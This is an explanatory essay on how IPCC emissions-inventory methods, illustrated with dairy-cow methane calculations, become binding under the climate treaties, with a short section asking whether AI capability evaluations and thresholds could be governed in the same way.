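# How IPCC emissions-accounting methods become treaty rules, and whether AI capability tests could work the same way

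## The treaties, the scientific panel and the measurement problem

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientific body of governments, publishes methods for estimating greenhouse gas emissions. Countries use these methods to draw up a national inventory, a yearly account of the greenhouse gases they emit and remove from the air, by source and by gas. The methods become obligatory only when the countries in a climate treaty adopt them by decision. Since the 1990s this arrangement has given nearly every government a common way of counting emissions, which governments have revised more than once without negotiating a new treaty. An international agreement limiting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do would face some of the same difficulties, because it too would depend on a measurement that governments accept.

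### Why an emissions treaty needs an agreed method

Governments estimate emissions from most sources because they cannot meter them all directly. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as the tonnes of coal that power stations burn in a year, by an average figure for the gas that each tonne releases. Using a different average or counting different sources gives a different total for the same country and year.

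If a treaty only asked countries to publish their figures, this problem would make comparison hard and do little other harm. It is more serious when a treaty sets numerical limits, as the Kyoto Protocol did (United Nations, 1997). Industrialised countries accepted a ceiling on their emissions for 2008 to 2012, with the aim of bringing their overall emissions at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Each country's ceiling, called its assigned amount, is its 1990 emissions, times a percentage that the protocol sets for that country, times five for the five years. The estimation method therefore affects both the ceiling, through the 1990 figure, and the emissions counted against it.

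A hypothetical country with a percentage of 95 and estimated 1990 emissions of 100 million tonnes may emit 0.95 × 100 × 5 = 475 million tonnes over the five years. It emits 94 million a year, or 470 million in all, and complies. Then researchers find that its gas pipelines leak more than the old method assumed, and a better method adds 4 million tonnes to every year. If the government applies the new method only to the five years under the limit, the total rises to 490 million tonnes and the country is in breach, although its actual emissions are the same. If it also applies the new method to 1990, the limit rises to 494 million tonnes and the country complies again. Parties to such a treaty therefore have to agree on a method and on when a new method starts to count.

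### Why the drafters left the method out of the treaty

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is the parent treaty that governments agreed in 1992. Its original text obliges every country to compile emissions inventories using comparable methods, but leaves the choice of methods to later meetings of the member countries (United Nations, *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*, 1992). The member countries were to agree on methods for the industrialised countries' calculations at their first session and review them regularly afterwards. Under the same article, these calculations should draw on the best available scientific knowledge.

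The convention does not explain this design, but two reasons are easy to infer. The first is that the methods are long. The IPCC's most recent general update has an overview chapter and five volumes, on general guidance, energy, industry, land use and waste. The second is that treaty amendments are slow. Countries must circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before they adopt it, and it then binds only the governments that formally accept it. A decision at a meeting does not need this formal acceptance. Estimates of methane from rice fields or leaks from gas wells improve every few years, so a method in the treaty text would have gone out of date while governments were still ratifying its replacement.

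*Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), a history written for the convention's secretariat, follows each article of the protocol through its drafts. The United States wanted the first meeting of the protocol's members to choose the best available emissions-accounting methods and to update them periodically. Some governments worried that this would mean adopting limits without knowing how strict they were. On 3 December 1997, eight days before the protocol was adopted, the chairman of the talks, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, offered three options: settle the methods in Kyoto in a separate decision, let each country use its own national methods, or wait for the first meeting of members. Most of those who spoke favoured the separate decision.

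Governments still faced the invented country's problem. They wanted to know how much they had promised, but they also wanted to use better methods as these became available. The United States and the European Union worked out the compromise. Members may revise the methods, but a revised method is used to judge compliance only with targets they adopt after the revision. Kyoto thus kept the methods outside the treaty but fixed them for each round of targets.

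### The three treaties and their meetings

Governments adopted the climate convention on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. It has 198 parties (197 states and the European Union), according to the UNFCCC secretariat's summary, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. The industrialised countries listed in its first annex, the Annex I Parties, took on stricter reporting duties, including an annual greenhouse gas inventory. Developing countries reported less often and in more general terms, and their reporting depended on funding. The Kyoto Protocol added numerical limits for Annex I Parties only. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, and all countries report under a single set of rules, with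 some latitude for developing countries that need it.

Each treaty has a meeting of its parties, which decides how to carry the treaty out. The convention's meeting is the Conference of the Parties (COP), which also serves as the meeting of the parties to the Kyoto Protocol (CMP) and to the Paris Agreement (CMA). Below, "treaty body" means any of the three, and "treaty decision" means a decision that one of them adopts.

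The Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), which the 1992 convention set up, does much of the preparation for these decisions. It is open to all parties, and its members are government representatives with competence in the relevant field. It answers the scientific and methodological questions that the COP puts to it. The UNFCCC's *Review of the Methodological work under the Convention and the Kyoto Protocol* describes its two usual tasks as collecting and sharing information, and recommending reporting guidelines for the COP to adopt. In a few cases, SBSTA has invited other organisations, including the IPCC, to develop methods.

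On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the United States to withdraw from both the convention and the IPCC, as the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, reported in *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). US membership of the Paris Agreement was due to end on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025). US membership of the convention is due to end on 27 February 2027, according to a later notice with the same title (2026).

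### The IPCC and its inventory task force

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, two UN agencies, founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are countries, although people often speak of it as a group of scientists. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations, put the number of members at 195 in *49th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2019). The member governments take all the major decisions in plenary meetings. Strictly, "the Panel" means these governments, not the experts who write the reports.

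Those experts are volunteers from universities, research institutes and government agencies, and the IPCC pays them no salary. They assess published research and do no new research for the IPCC. The IPCC is best known for its large assessment reports on the state of climate science, but it also produces methodology reports, which give countries practical guidance for compiling inventories. The main one in use is the *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, which the *2019 Refinement* updates and supplements. More than 280 experts from 47 countries prepared the *Refinement*, according to *2019 Refinement to the 2006 IPCC Guidelines*, a presentation by Kranjc (2019), then head of the unit that supports the work.

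A separate branch of the IPCC, the Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, oversees the writing of methodology reports. Its co-chair Enoki (2023) described its job as developing and improving the methods and software countries use to calculate their emissions, and encouraging their use. Two co-chairs lead the task force, and twelve other bureau members advise them on reports, expert meetings and workshops.

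The daily work needs permanent staff rather than volunteers, so a technical support unit does it from the offices of the Institute for Global Environmental Strategies (IGES) in Hayama, Japan. IGES has housed the unit since September 1999, and the Japanese government pays for it. From 1991 until then, one of the IPCC's scientific working groups ran the programme with the OECD and the International Energy Agency, two intergovernmental organisations in Paris. The task force also keeps a public database of emission factors (the average amount of gas emitted per unit of activity), where compilers can look for figures that fit their own country better than the standard ones. Compilers are responsible for checking that a figure suits their purpose, according to the IPCC's leaflet *Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (2018).

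### Five steps from a draft to a checked figure

The work passes through five sets of hands. The 2006 Guidelines have been through all of them:

1. Experts write the method. The task force's bureau chooses the authors, largely from names that governments and observer organisations put forward, and the authors revise their drafts after comments from other experts and from governments.
2. The Panel accepts the report. In the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), "acceptance" means that governments endorse a text as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having negotiated it line by line. The Panel endorsed the Guidelines in 2006, and at that point no country had to use them.
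3. A treaty body makes the method binding. Annex I Parties had to use the Guidelines from 2015. In December 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement extended the duty to every party, in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018).
4. Countries apply it. Each government collects its own data, chooses among the methods that the Guidelines offer for each source, and submits the result. The first reports under the Paris rules were due by the end of 2024, although the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion.
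5. Reviewers check the figures. Teams of technical experts, whom governments and international organisations nominate to a UN roster, examine the reports. The Paris rules require them to do so in a facilitative and non-punitive way.

The first legal duty to use the Guidelines came nine years after the second step, and the Paris decision came twelve years after that step. The delay is a drawback of the arrangement, but it also gave governments time to see how a method would affect their own figures before they committed to it.

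Mostly the same governments take part in three of the five steps, with a different role in each. As members of the Panel, they judge whether a report is a sound account of the science. In the treaty bodies, they decide whether to be bound by it, and at home they have to carry it out. Delegates try to keep these roles separate. When the Panel met in Kyoto in 2019 to consider the *Refinement*, Saudi Arabia and Egypt wanted its overview chapter to mention the money and training that countries might need to use it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the United Kingdom replied that others, including the climate convention, would decide on the implications of using the report, and Norway urged the Panel to keep its remit separate from the convention's. The concern was noted in the record of the meeting but not in the chapter.

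### What measuring AI capability involves

A rule about AI systems could depend on measurement in much the same way. Suppose governments agreed not to allow the public release of any AI system that can, without human help, break into at least half of an agreed set of protected test networks. This rule would depend on the same three ideas as any other rule of its kind.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it usually does. Here, evaluators let the system attack the networks and count the break-ins. Developers train many systems to refuse harmful requests, but a system that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it, so counting only refusals would tell an evaluator very little about its ability. A user who finds a way around the refusal can then use that ability.

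Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a system's full ability. They can word the request better, give the system tools such as a program for running code, train it further on similar problems (fine-tuning), or allow it more time and more attempts. This effort can change the score a great deal. Even when both measurements are correct, a system might break into 40 per cent of the networks with three attempts at each and 60 per cent with a hundred.

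A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a rule takes effect, here one half. If the system gets three attempts, it scores below the threshold and its developer may release it, but if it gets a hundred, it scores above the threshold and the release is illegal. The government of the developer's country would have a motive to prefer the first test, and a rival government the second. As with the leaking pipelines, changing the method changes who is in breach, even though the thing being measured stays the same.

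If the parties wrote the whole test into the treaty, including the list of networks and the number of attempts, it would soon become unreliable. Defences change, so a network that is well protected one year is easy to attack a few years later, and developers who know the list can train their systems on it. Like the climate negotiators, the parties would need a method that is specific enough for governments to know what they have promised but that experts can still replace.

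The climate arrangement is worth considering as a model mainly because governments with opposed interests, including oil exporters and low-lying islands, have used it for decades to agree on common methods and revise them. The experts who write those methods have no power to impose them. Under the Paris Agreement, countries use emissions inventories to show others their progress towards targets they chose themselves, whereas under Kyoto the inventory figure determined whether a country had kept within a legal limit. A rule forbidding the release of an AI system above a threshold would depend on measurement at least as heavily as Kyoto did.

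## What an inventory method contains

The 2006 Guidelines are instructions for inventory compilers, the officials and consultants who put together a country's figures. For most emission sources, they contain equations, up to three methods, a decision tree for choosing among them, standard values for countries with no data of their own, and advice on uncertainty and on keeping figures consistent from year to year. A herd of one million dairy cows in an invented Western European country shows how these parts work together.

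### The basic equation

Microbes in a cow's stomach produce methane as they break down feed, and the cow belches it out. Inventories list this source as enteric fermentation. In its primer on the Guidelines, the IPCC (2008) writes the multiplication behind most estimates as:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

The activity data here are the number of cows, and the emission factor is the methane that one cow gives off in a year. The Guidelines supply a standard factor, or default, for each region of the world. For Western European dairy cows it is 117 kilograms, according to Wolf, Asrar and West (2017), in *Revised methane emissions factors and spatially distributed annual carbon fluxes for global livestock*. The compiler therefore reports:

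1,000,000 cows × 117 kg = 117,000 tonnes of methane

Defining the two numbers takes more care than the arithmetic. A dairy cow here is a mature animal in milk. Calves and heifers count as "other cattle", which have a default factor of 57 kilograms. If the statistics office counted 100,000 heifers as dairy cows, the estimate would be 6,000 tonnes too high. Methane from manure is a separate source with its own factor.

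Other rules settle which country counts which emissions. The carbon dioxide from a car counts toward the country where the driver bought the fuel, and a leak from a cross-border pipeline counts toward the country where the leaking stretch lies. Without such rules, two governments could both report the same tonne or both leave it out.

Some sources need a different kind of equation. Waste in a landfill rots for decades, so the Guidelines use a decay model that spreads the methane emissions over those years.

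### Where the default comes from

The figure of 117 kilograms is itself the result of a calculation about an average cow. The Guidelines' equation, which *Revisiting enteric methane emissions from domestic ruminants and their δ13CCH4 source signature* applies to herds worldwide, starts from the energy in the animal's feed. The average Western European cow in the 2006 Guidelines eats feed containing 275.4 megajoules a day and loses 6.5 per cent of that energy as methane. A kilogram of methane holds 55.65 megajoules. Over a year this gives:

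275.4 × 0.065 × 365 ÷ 55.65 ≈ 117 kg

This cow weighs 600 kilograms and gives 6,000 kilograms of milk a year, but these figures are rather out of date. Wolf and colleagues found that the publications behind the Guidelines' livestock figures date from 1976 to 2004, most of them from the 1980s and 1990s. When they put newer European data into the same equations, the cow weighed 624 kilograms, gave 6,935 kilograms of milk a year, ate 304.9 megajoules a day and emitted 130.6 kilograms of methane. The change was much larger in East and South-East Asia, where the methane factor rose from 68 to 153.2 kilograms.

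In the 2019 *Refinement*, the IPCC replaced a default only where the latest science differed significantly from the 2006 value, according to its overview chapter (IPCC, 2019). It also divided livestock into high-productivity and low-productivity classes, according to *Greenhouse gas emissions from livestock* (Nugrahaeningtyas, Lee and Park, 2024), a review of how the editions differ. *Estimation of methane greenhouse gas emissions from livestock in Egypt* had no national factors to use, so it applied the *Refinement*'s low-productivity default of 62 kilograms for dairy cattle. The 2006 default for Africa was 46 kilograms, so a change of edition alone can raise an estimate by about a third.

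### Three tiers of method

The Guidelines usually offer three levels of method, called tiers. Tier 1 is the calculation above, and it needs only a count of animals, which most governments can take from national or international statistics. Tier 2 keeps the feed-energy equation but uses national data on the cows' weight, milk and diet. Tier 3 usually means detailed modelling and needs the most data.

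A higher tier gives a more accurate total and can show changes that tier 1 cannot. Amon (2021), in *Inventory reporting of livestock emissions*, estimated Austria's livestock emissions for 1990 and 2011. Milk output per cow rose from 3,791 to 6,227 kilograms, and the methane factor per dairy cow rose by about 21 per cent. A compiler using one default for both years would have missed that increase. Tier 1 would miss reductions too. If farmers in the invented country switched to a feed that cut each cow's methane by a tenth, a tier 1 inventory would still report 117,000 tonnes. Amon points out that a measure helps a country meet its target only if the inventory can show the measure's effect.

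The drawback is cost. *Enteric methane emission factors of smallholder dairy farming systems across intensification gradients* used data collected on about 2,500 cattle in 480 households in the central highlands of Ethiopia. It reports 73 kilograms of methane per cow in urban farming, 69 on the edges of towns and 34 in the countryside, so no single default could fit all three. Most countries in Sub-Saharan Africa nevertheless rely on defaults for this source. Nugrahaeningtyas and colleagues report that 63 countries had used tier 2 for at least one type of livestock by 2017.

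Tier 2 also has regional assumptions. *Evaluation of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) equations* (Colombini, Rota Graziosi and colleagues, 2023) found that the 2019 equations predicted methane adequately for cows on Mediterranean diets, but proposed local values for digestibility and for the share of energy lost as methane, because hay-based diets are harder to digest. *A Review of Livestock Methane Emission Factors*, written for Ireland's EPA, concluded that Irish research could replace estimates from other countries in the national tier 2 method.

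### Key categories and the decision tree

Few governments have the resources to use the best method for every source, so the Guidelines direct effort to the sources that matter most, called key categories. *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the *Refinement*, sets out the test. The compiler converts every gas to its carbon dioxide equivalent and ranks the sources by their share of the total. The key categories are the largest sources that together make up 95 per cent of total emissions.

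At 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide to one of methane, the million cows come to about 3.3 million tonnes. In an invented national inventory the ranking might be:

| Source | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Road traffic | 26.0 | 66.0 |
| Heating of buildings | 16.0 | 82.0 |
| Steel and cement | 7.0 | 89.0 |
| Landfills | 3.7 | 92.7 |
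| Dairy cows | 3.3 | 96.0 |
| Fertilised soils | 2.2 | 98.2 |
| All smaller sources | 1.8 | 100.0 |

The running total passes 95 per cent when dairy cows are added, so they are the last key category. Under the UNFCCC's Paris rules, developing countries that need flexibility may lower the threshold to 85 per cent. Such a country with the same table could stop at steel and cement, and dairy cows would not be a key category.

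A second ranking orders sources by how much they contributed to the change since the first year of the inventory, so it picks up small sources that are growing or shrinking fast. The first ranking counts the carbon dioxide that forests and other sinks remove from the air as a positive number, because a large removal needs as much care as a large emission.

The result also depends on how finely the compiler divides the sources. If the invented country split its herd into ten equal groups by breed, each group would emit 0.3 million tonnes and none would be key. Goodwin and colleagues therefore advise against splitting a source whose parts share one method and one factor. Another weakness is that the ranking uses the same estimates whose quality is in question. If the compiler used the African default of 46 kilograms for these cows, the herd's emissions would come to 1.3 million tonnes. The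 herd would then drop off the list, and the compiler would no longer be expected to find a better factor. Partly for this reason, Goodwin and colleagues also tell compilers to consider sources with suspected high uncertainty, whatever their rank.

A decision tree then leads from the ranking to a method. In its general form it has three questions:

1. Is the source a key category? If not, the compiler may use any method in the Guidelines that suits the available data.
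2. If it is, do the data exist for the recommended method? If so, the compiler uses that method.
3. If they do not, can the compiler collect them without taking too much from the other key categories? If so, the compiler collects them. If not, the compiler uses a simpler method and records why.

Cattle have their own decision tree, which normally leads to tier 2 or 3 when cattle are a key source. The invented country should therefore use a more detailed method than the default of 117 kilograms, unless it lacks the resources.

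### Uncertainty

Inventories give uncertainty as a percentage above and below the estimate, forming a range with a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. When quantities are multiplied together, the simplest method in the Guidelines for combining their uncertainties is to square each percentage, add the squares and take the square root.

Suppose the compiler trusts the herd count to within 5 per cent. Wolf and colleagues give 30 per cent as the IPCC's uncertainty for its livestock methane factors. A cautious compiler might assume 40 per cent, since one country's cows may differ from the regional average. The combined uncertainty is then:

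√(5² + 40²) = √1,625 ≈ 40 per cent

The true figure could lie anywhere between about 70,000 and 164,000 tonnes. Error in the herd count adds little to this uncertainty. A perfect census would leave it at 40 per cent, whereas halving the uncertainty of the emission factor would reduce it to about 21 per cent. A government that can fund only one study should therefore study what the cows eat and emit.

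When adding sources together, the compiler applies the same rule to uncertainties in tonnes instead of percentages. An uncertainty of 3 per cent on the power stations' 40 million tonnes is 1.2 million tonnes. The cows emit only one-twelfth as much, 3.3 million tonnes, but their 40 per cent uncertainty is 1.3 million tonnes, so they add slightly more uncertainty to the national total.

The GHG Management Institute, which trains inventory reviewers, notes that this arithmetic assumes bell-shaped errors and works poorly when errors are linked across datasets or years. Such links are common. Countries that use the same regional default share its error, so their errors do not cancel out when their totals are added. For that reason, Wolf and colleagues added the uncertainties of different countries directly, which gives a wider range.

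An error that is the same every year can cancel out when a country calculates the percentage change in its emissions. If the herd falls from 1.1 million to 1 million cows, emissions fall by 9 per cent whether each cow emits 70 kilograms or 164, as long as that figure doesn't change between years. Countries can therefore know their trend much better than their total. The Paris rules require countries to estimate the uncertainty of both in numbers, although developing countries that lack the data may describe the uncertainty of their key categories in words.

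### Recalculation

Suppose the compiler now replaces 117 kilograms with the updated 130.6. The estimate rises by 13,600 tonnes, or 11.6 per cent, although the country has not gained a single cow. What readers of the inventory conclude depends on how the compiler treats the earlier years (figures in tonnes of methane):

| Year | Cows | New factor in 2024 only | New factor in every year |
|---|---|---|---|
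| 2022 | 1,000,000 | 117,000 | 130,600 |
| 2023 | 1,000,000 | 117,000 | 130,600 |
| 2024 | 1,000,000 | 130,600 | 130,600 |
| Apparent change | none | +11.6% | none |

The first set of results shows a jump in emissions that never happened. Recalculation removes it by re-estimating the earlier years with the new method, as in the leaking pipelines example. The Paris rules require this. Where data for early years no longer exist, compilers should fill the gap by interpolation or similar techniques from the Guidelines.

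Amon calculated emissions from the same Austrian herds under the IPCC's 1996 and 2006 methods. The main difference was the share of feed energy that cattle are assumed to lose as methane, which the IPCC had raised from 6 to 6.5 per cent. The newer method raised the estimate for 1990 from 178,700 to 192,800 tonnes, and the one for 2011 from 153,100 to 165,000. Emissions fell by about 14 per cent under either method. If Austria had updated only the 2011 estimate, the fall would have looked like 8 per cent.

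Recalculation sometimes changes the trend. For manure, the same change of edition increased the estimated fall in emissions from 8.3 per cent to 14 per cent, partly because the rates for converting gases into carbon dioxide equivalent also changed. In such a case the new trend may be the better estimate.

Applying the new factor to earlier years can also overcorrect. The factor for Western Europe is higher partly because cows have become larger and more productive, so a compiler who applies 130.6 kilograms to 1990 removes that real increase along with the false one. Wolf and colleagues avoided this by raising the factor in equal steps from the old value in 1990 to the new one in 2012, which gives 123.8 kilograms for 2001. A compiler with yearly national data on milk and feed can do better by calculating a separate tier 2 factor for each year.

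### National methods and what countries must justify

Under the Paris rules, a country may replace an IPCC method with a national one that better reflects its circumstances, as long as the national method is consistent with the Guidelines. It must explain the method, data and values it chose. The invented country could use its own model of cow digestion on these terms, without getting permission first.

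If a country lacks the resources for a higher tier in a key category, it may use tier 1, but it must document why it did not follow the decision tree and should prioritize that category for improvement. It should also list any source it leaves out that the Guidelines have a method for, and explain the omission. In the reporting tables, it uses standard codes instead of blanks so that readers can tell why a figure is missing and don't take the gap for a mistake: "NO" for an activity that does not occur in the country, "NE" for emissions it has not estimated, and "C" for figures it keeps confidential.

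Five principles govern these choices, and the Paris rules take their definitions of them directly from the Guidelines. An inventory is transparent if outsiders can see how the compiler reached 117,000 tonnes, accurate if its estimates are neither too high nor too low as far as anyone can judge, and complete if it covers every source or explains the gaps. It is consistent if differences between years reflect real differences in emissions, and comparable if readers can compare it with other countries' inventories.

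Making inventories more accurate can make them harder to compare. If every government used the regional default, differences between neighbours would come only from the size of their herds, but most of the figures would be somewhat wrong. National factors are more accurate, but part of the difference between two countries may then come from their methods. Amon notes that critics of earlier editions often raised this trade-off and considers the tiers a reasonable way to handle it. That seems fair, since a tier 2 total still fits into the same table as everyone else's, and the accompanying explanation lets a reader see how much of the difference is due to method.

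### Tools for small administrations

A ministry with two or three people working on the inventory cannot study thousands of cattle. It can search the task force's public Emission Factor Database for an option between a regional default and a new study, such as a factor from a place with similar climate, animals and feed. The compiler has to explain the choice, as with any other national value.

The IPCC Inventory Software does the calculations. In *IPCC Inventory Software*, a presentation from the task force's technical support unit, Pyrozhenko (2019) demonstrated the livestock section at the UN climate conference in Madrid. The user enters the region, the temperature and the types of animal, and chooses among 17 ways of managing manure. The program then provides worksheets for tier 1 or tier 2. The 2006 Guidelines supplied printed worksheets only for tier 1, so the software makes the more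 demanding tier 2 calculation easier to attempt.

Neither tool can supply data on a country's own cows. A government without such data can still comply by using a herd count from international statistics and the default factor. If the cows are a key category, it must also explain in writing why it did not use a more detailed method.

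## How the IPCC writes and accepts a method

The IPCC follows a procedure that takes several years to produce default values such as the 117 kilograms of methane per dairy cow. The *2027 IPCC Methodology Report on Inventories for Short-lived Climate Forcers*, now in preparation, illustrates each stage of the procedure. Short-lived climate forcers are substances that warm or cool the planet and typically stay in the air for less than two decades. The report will cover seven of them, including nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, ammonia and black carbon, the dark component of soot. It will leave out methane because the existing Guidelines already cover it.

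### The mandate and the outline

The Panel decides whether a report will be written. In Kyoto in May 2019, it asked the inventory task force for one on short-lived forcers. Experts met online in 2021 and 2022 to discuss which substances and sources the report could cover, and participants at a scoping meeting in Brisbane drafted an outline in February 2024. Governments, bureau members and observer organisations (outside bodies that the Panel admits to its sessions, such as the International Organization for Standardization) nominate people for a scoping meeting, and the task force's bureau chooses among them.

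The outline then went to the Panel, which met in Sofia from 27 July to 2 August 2024. Besides listing the chapters, the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2024) sets the terms of reference, a work plan and instructions to the authors. They must provide at least a tier 1 method for each source they cover, with all the default values it needs, and hand over the background data so that others can replicate each default. They should write step-by-step instructions. They may not use the word "shall" and should write "good practice is" instead, which leaves the treaty bodies to decide what countries must do.

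Governments argued for days over this outline, according to *Governments approve IPCC's Short-Lived Climate Forcers Methodology Report outline* (Bomzan, 2024), an account for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation focused on developing countries. The task force's co-chairs wanted to call the report a supplement to the 2006 Guidelines. India objected that any link to the Guidelines would tie the report to obligations under other agreements, and China wanted the report to be independent of mandatory reporting. Denmark, Spain, Sweden and the United States preferred a supplement. The co-chairs pointed out that even a supplement has no status under the climate treaties until the parties decide to use it, but the final title does not mention the Guidelines. The terms of reference still require the report to build on the Guidelines' methods and keep their tiers, so the objectors changed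 the title more than the content.

The dispute over hydrogen did affect the content. The United States insisted on including hydrogen, which affects the climate indirectly. China, India and Saudi Arabia replied that the research was immature and that the IPCC's latest assessment had not listed hydrogen among the short-lived climate forcers. China also asked whether the United States had an economic interest in the matter. On the last day, governments agreed to put hydrogen in an appendix subtitled "Basis for future methodological development". The IPCC uses such appendices when too little is known for countries to agree on a full method.

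Governments thus settled a scientific question, whether hydrogen was ready for a method, before the bureau had chosen any authors. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes the approval of outlines as a struggle over who controls a report's narrative. It also notes that an outline leaves authors a lot of freedom in how they treat each topic.

### Choosing the authors

The task force's bureau selects the authors from the nominations, under the Panel's general guidance, and may add experts it knows from their publications. Under IPCC procedures, it should aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience. Each group of authors should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more. The bureau reports to the Panel on how far it met these aims.

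A government can therefore nominate authors but cannot appoint them. It influences the choice only indirectly, through the Panel, which elects the bureau. The selected authors can include people from rival countries. For example, a Russian, Veronika Ginzburg, and an American, Steve Smith, are the coordinating lead authors of the volume of general guidance, according to the IPCC's *List of Coordinating Lead Authors, Lead Authors and Review Editors* (2025). Coordinating lead authors are responsible for a major part of the report, and lead authors write its sections. Both can enlist contributing authors, who supply text or data. In December 2025 the IPCC (2025) counted more than 140 authors from 50 countries.

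Complete independence is not possible, since national governments or industry fund most of the people who compile inventories. The IPCC asks authors to declare their interests before appointment and to report changes every year. Its policy distinguishes a conflict of interest, where someone could gain directly from a report's content, from bias, which is a strongly held view. A conflict that the bureau cannot resolve may exclude a candidate, but the bureau handles bias by putting people with different views on the same team. The policy also tells anyone who helped write a text to avoid accepting it later on behalf of a government. A ministry can still employ an author and send a different official to the plenary.

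### Drafting and review

The authors discuss their drafts in closed meetings so they can speak freely, and the drafts stay confidential until the Panel accepts the report. They first met in Bilbao in March 2025 and again in Istanbul in October, and finished the first draft for review at the end of that year.

Only experts reviewed this draft, from 5 January to 27 February 2026. Under the procedures, governments receive the first draft for information, along with a list of the reviewers in their country. *IPCC TFI Work on Short-lived Climate Forcers (SLCFs)* (Shermanau, 2026), a presentation from the task force's support unit, reports that 1,126 experts registered and 334 of them sent 6,365 comments. The general volume drew 37 per cent of the comments and the hydrogen appendix 3 per cent. The open problems included old default factors, whether a single global default could serve regions with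 different technologies, and which kinds of particles the mandate covered. Governments had also argued over particles in Sofia, where they deleted the outline's references to PM2.5, the fine particles that air-quality rules limit. The authors worked through the comments in Rome in April 2026.

Governments and experts reviewed the second draft from 31 August to 25 October 2026. Each government sends a single set of comments, so its ministries have to settle their differences first. The authors can use only research that journals had accepted, or that was otherwise public, by 24 August 2026. They are due to meet in Bangkok from 8 to 11 December to write the final draft. Only governments will review it, from 29 March to 24 May 2027, before it goes to the Panel.

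The authors must consider every comment, record their response and explain any rejection. Review editors check this work. Each chapter normally has two to four, usually including a member of the bureau and an independent expert, and none may have written or reviewed the chapter. They advise the authors on controversial points and report in writing to the Panel. After acceptance the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so a compiler who doubts a default can check whether anyone objected to it and how the authors answered. For the 2019 *Refinement* the IPCC also published the review editors' reports.

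A government's comment has the same formal weight as a single expert's. The authors must answer it but do not have to follow it, and they remain responsible for the final text. They must also record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

How well the review works depends partly on the review editors. In a paper for the Panel's March 2026 meeting, the IPCC secretariat (2026) listed weaknesses in the arrangements for them. The number of review editors was inconsistent, and some shared an institution or region with the authors they were checking. The paper also mentioned the growing number of comments. The first draft of the short-lived forcers report received about 45 per author.

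### Adoption and acceptance

At the same meeting, the Panel adopts a methodology report's Overview Chapter section by section and accepts the rest of the report, including all its equations and default values, as a whole. The Overview Chapter briefly describes the report's background, structure and main features. The task force's co-chairs draft it, and delegates can negotiate the wording of each section.

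The IPCC reserves line-by-line approval, its strictest procedure, for the summaries for policymakers of its climate science reports. A methodology report has no such summary, and its cover must state that the Panel accepted the report but that it was "not approved in detail".

According to the procedures, the reports get this lighter treatment because their length and technical detail limit the changes that delegates can sensibly make in a meeting. The short-lived forcers report, for example, will have five volumes. Accepting a report as a whole also makes it harder for delegations to bargain over individual numbers, such as by trading the default for ammonia from manure against another country's preferred figure for diesel engines. The Panel could still change a number, because the procedures describe only the changes it will "normally" make.

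Governments can also affect the chapters by negotiating the wording of the Overview Chapter. Once the Panel has accepted a report, authors may make only minor editorial changes and any edits needed to make the chapters consistent with the Overview Chapter. A sentence negotiated there can therefore require a change to the technical text. The authors must list such changes in writing by the end of the meeting.

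### When governments cannot agree

The Panel works by consensus. If it judges that consensus on a report is not possible, Principle 10(b) of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) requires it to explain the differing views and record them on request. Scientific, technical and socio-economic disagreements go into the report itself, and disagreements about policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting.

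If a government thinks the default for black carbon from cooking stoves is too high, its scientific objection belongs in the report, next to the number, while any complaint that the meeting gave it too little time to make its case belongs in the meeting record. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Panel referred to this rule in May 2019 when it accepted the *Refinement* over a few delegates' objections.

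On paper, an objector can have the objection recorded but has no veto. The rule is weak because the Panel itself must judge that consensus is impossible, with no set test or deadline. Delegates who want a change can keep talking for as long as the others still hope to persuade them. The rule also covers only the endorsement of reports. For procedural decisions, Principle 10(a) refers the Panel to the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization.

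### Correcting errors after publication

After the press drew attention to errors in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, an outside review of its working methods led the Panel to adopt an error-correction protocol in 2011. The protocol applies only to errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. It would cover a misprint in the 2006 Guidelines, such as 171 kilograms of methane per cow instead of 117, but not the newer European data that give 130.6 kilograms. Those data are new knowledge, which the IPCC can take into account only in a new report.

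For an error in a chapter, the steps are:

1. The IPCC secretariat registers the claim and passes it to the task force's current co-chairs. They and the bureau can close the case if they agree that it needs no action.
2. Otherwise, the co-chairs consult the chapter's coordinating lead authors. If the authors agree that there is an error, they write a correction, with outside experts if necessary, and the bureau approves it.
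3. If the authors disagree, they explain why in writing. A small group of bureau members and at least one other expert then has two months to give its view.
4. If the group finds an error and the authors still do not agree on a correction, the IPCC Chair appoints a committee of at least three experts who did not work on the chapter.

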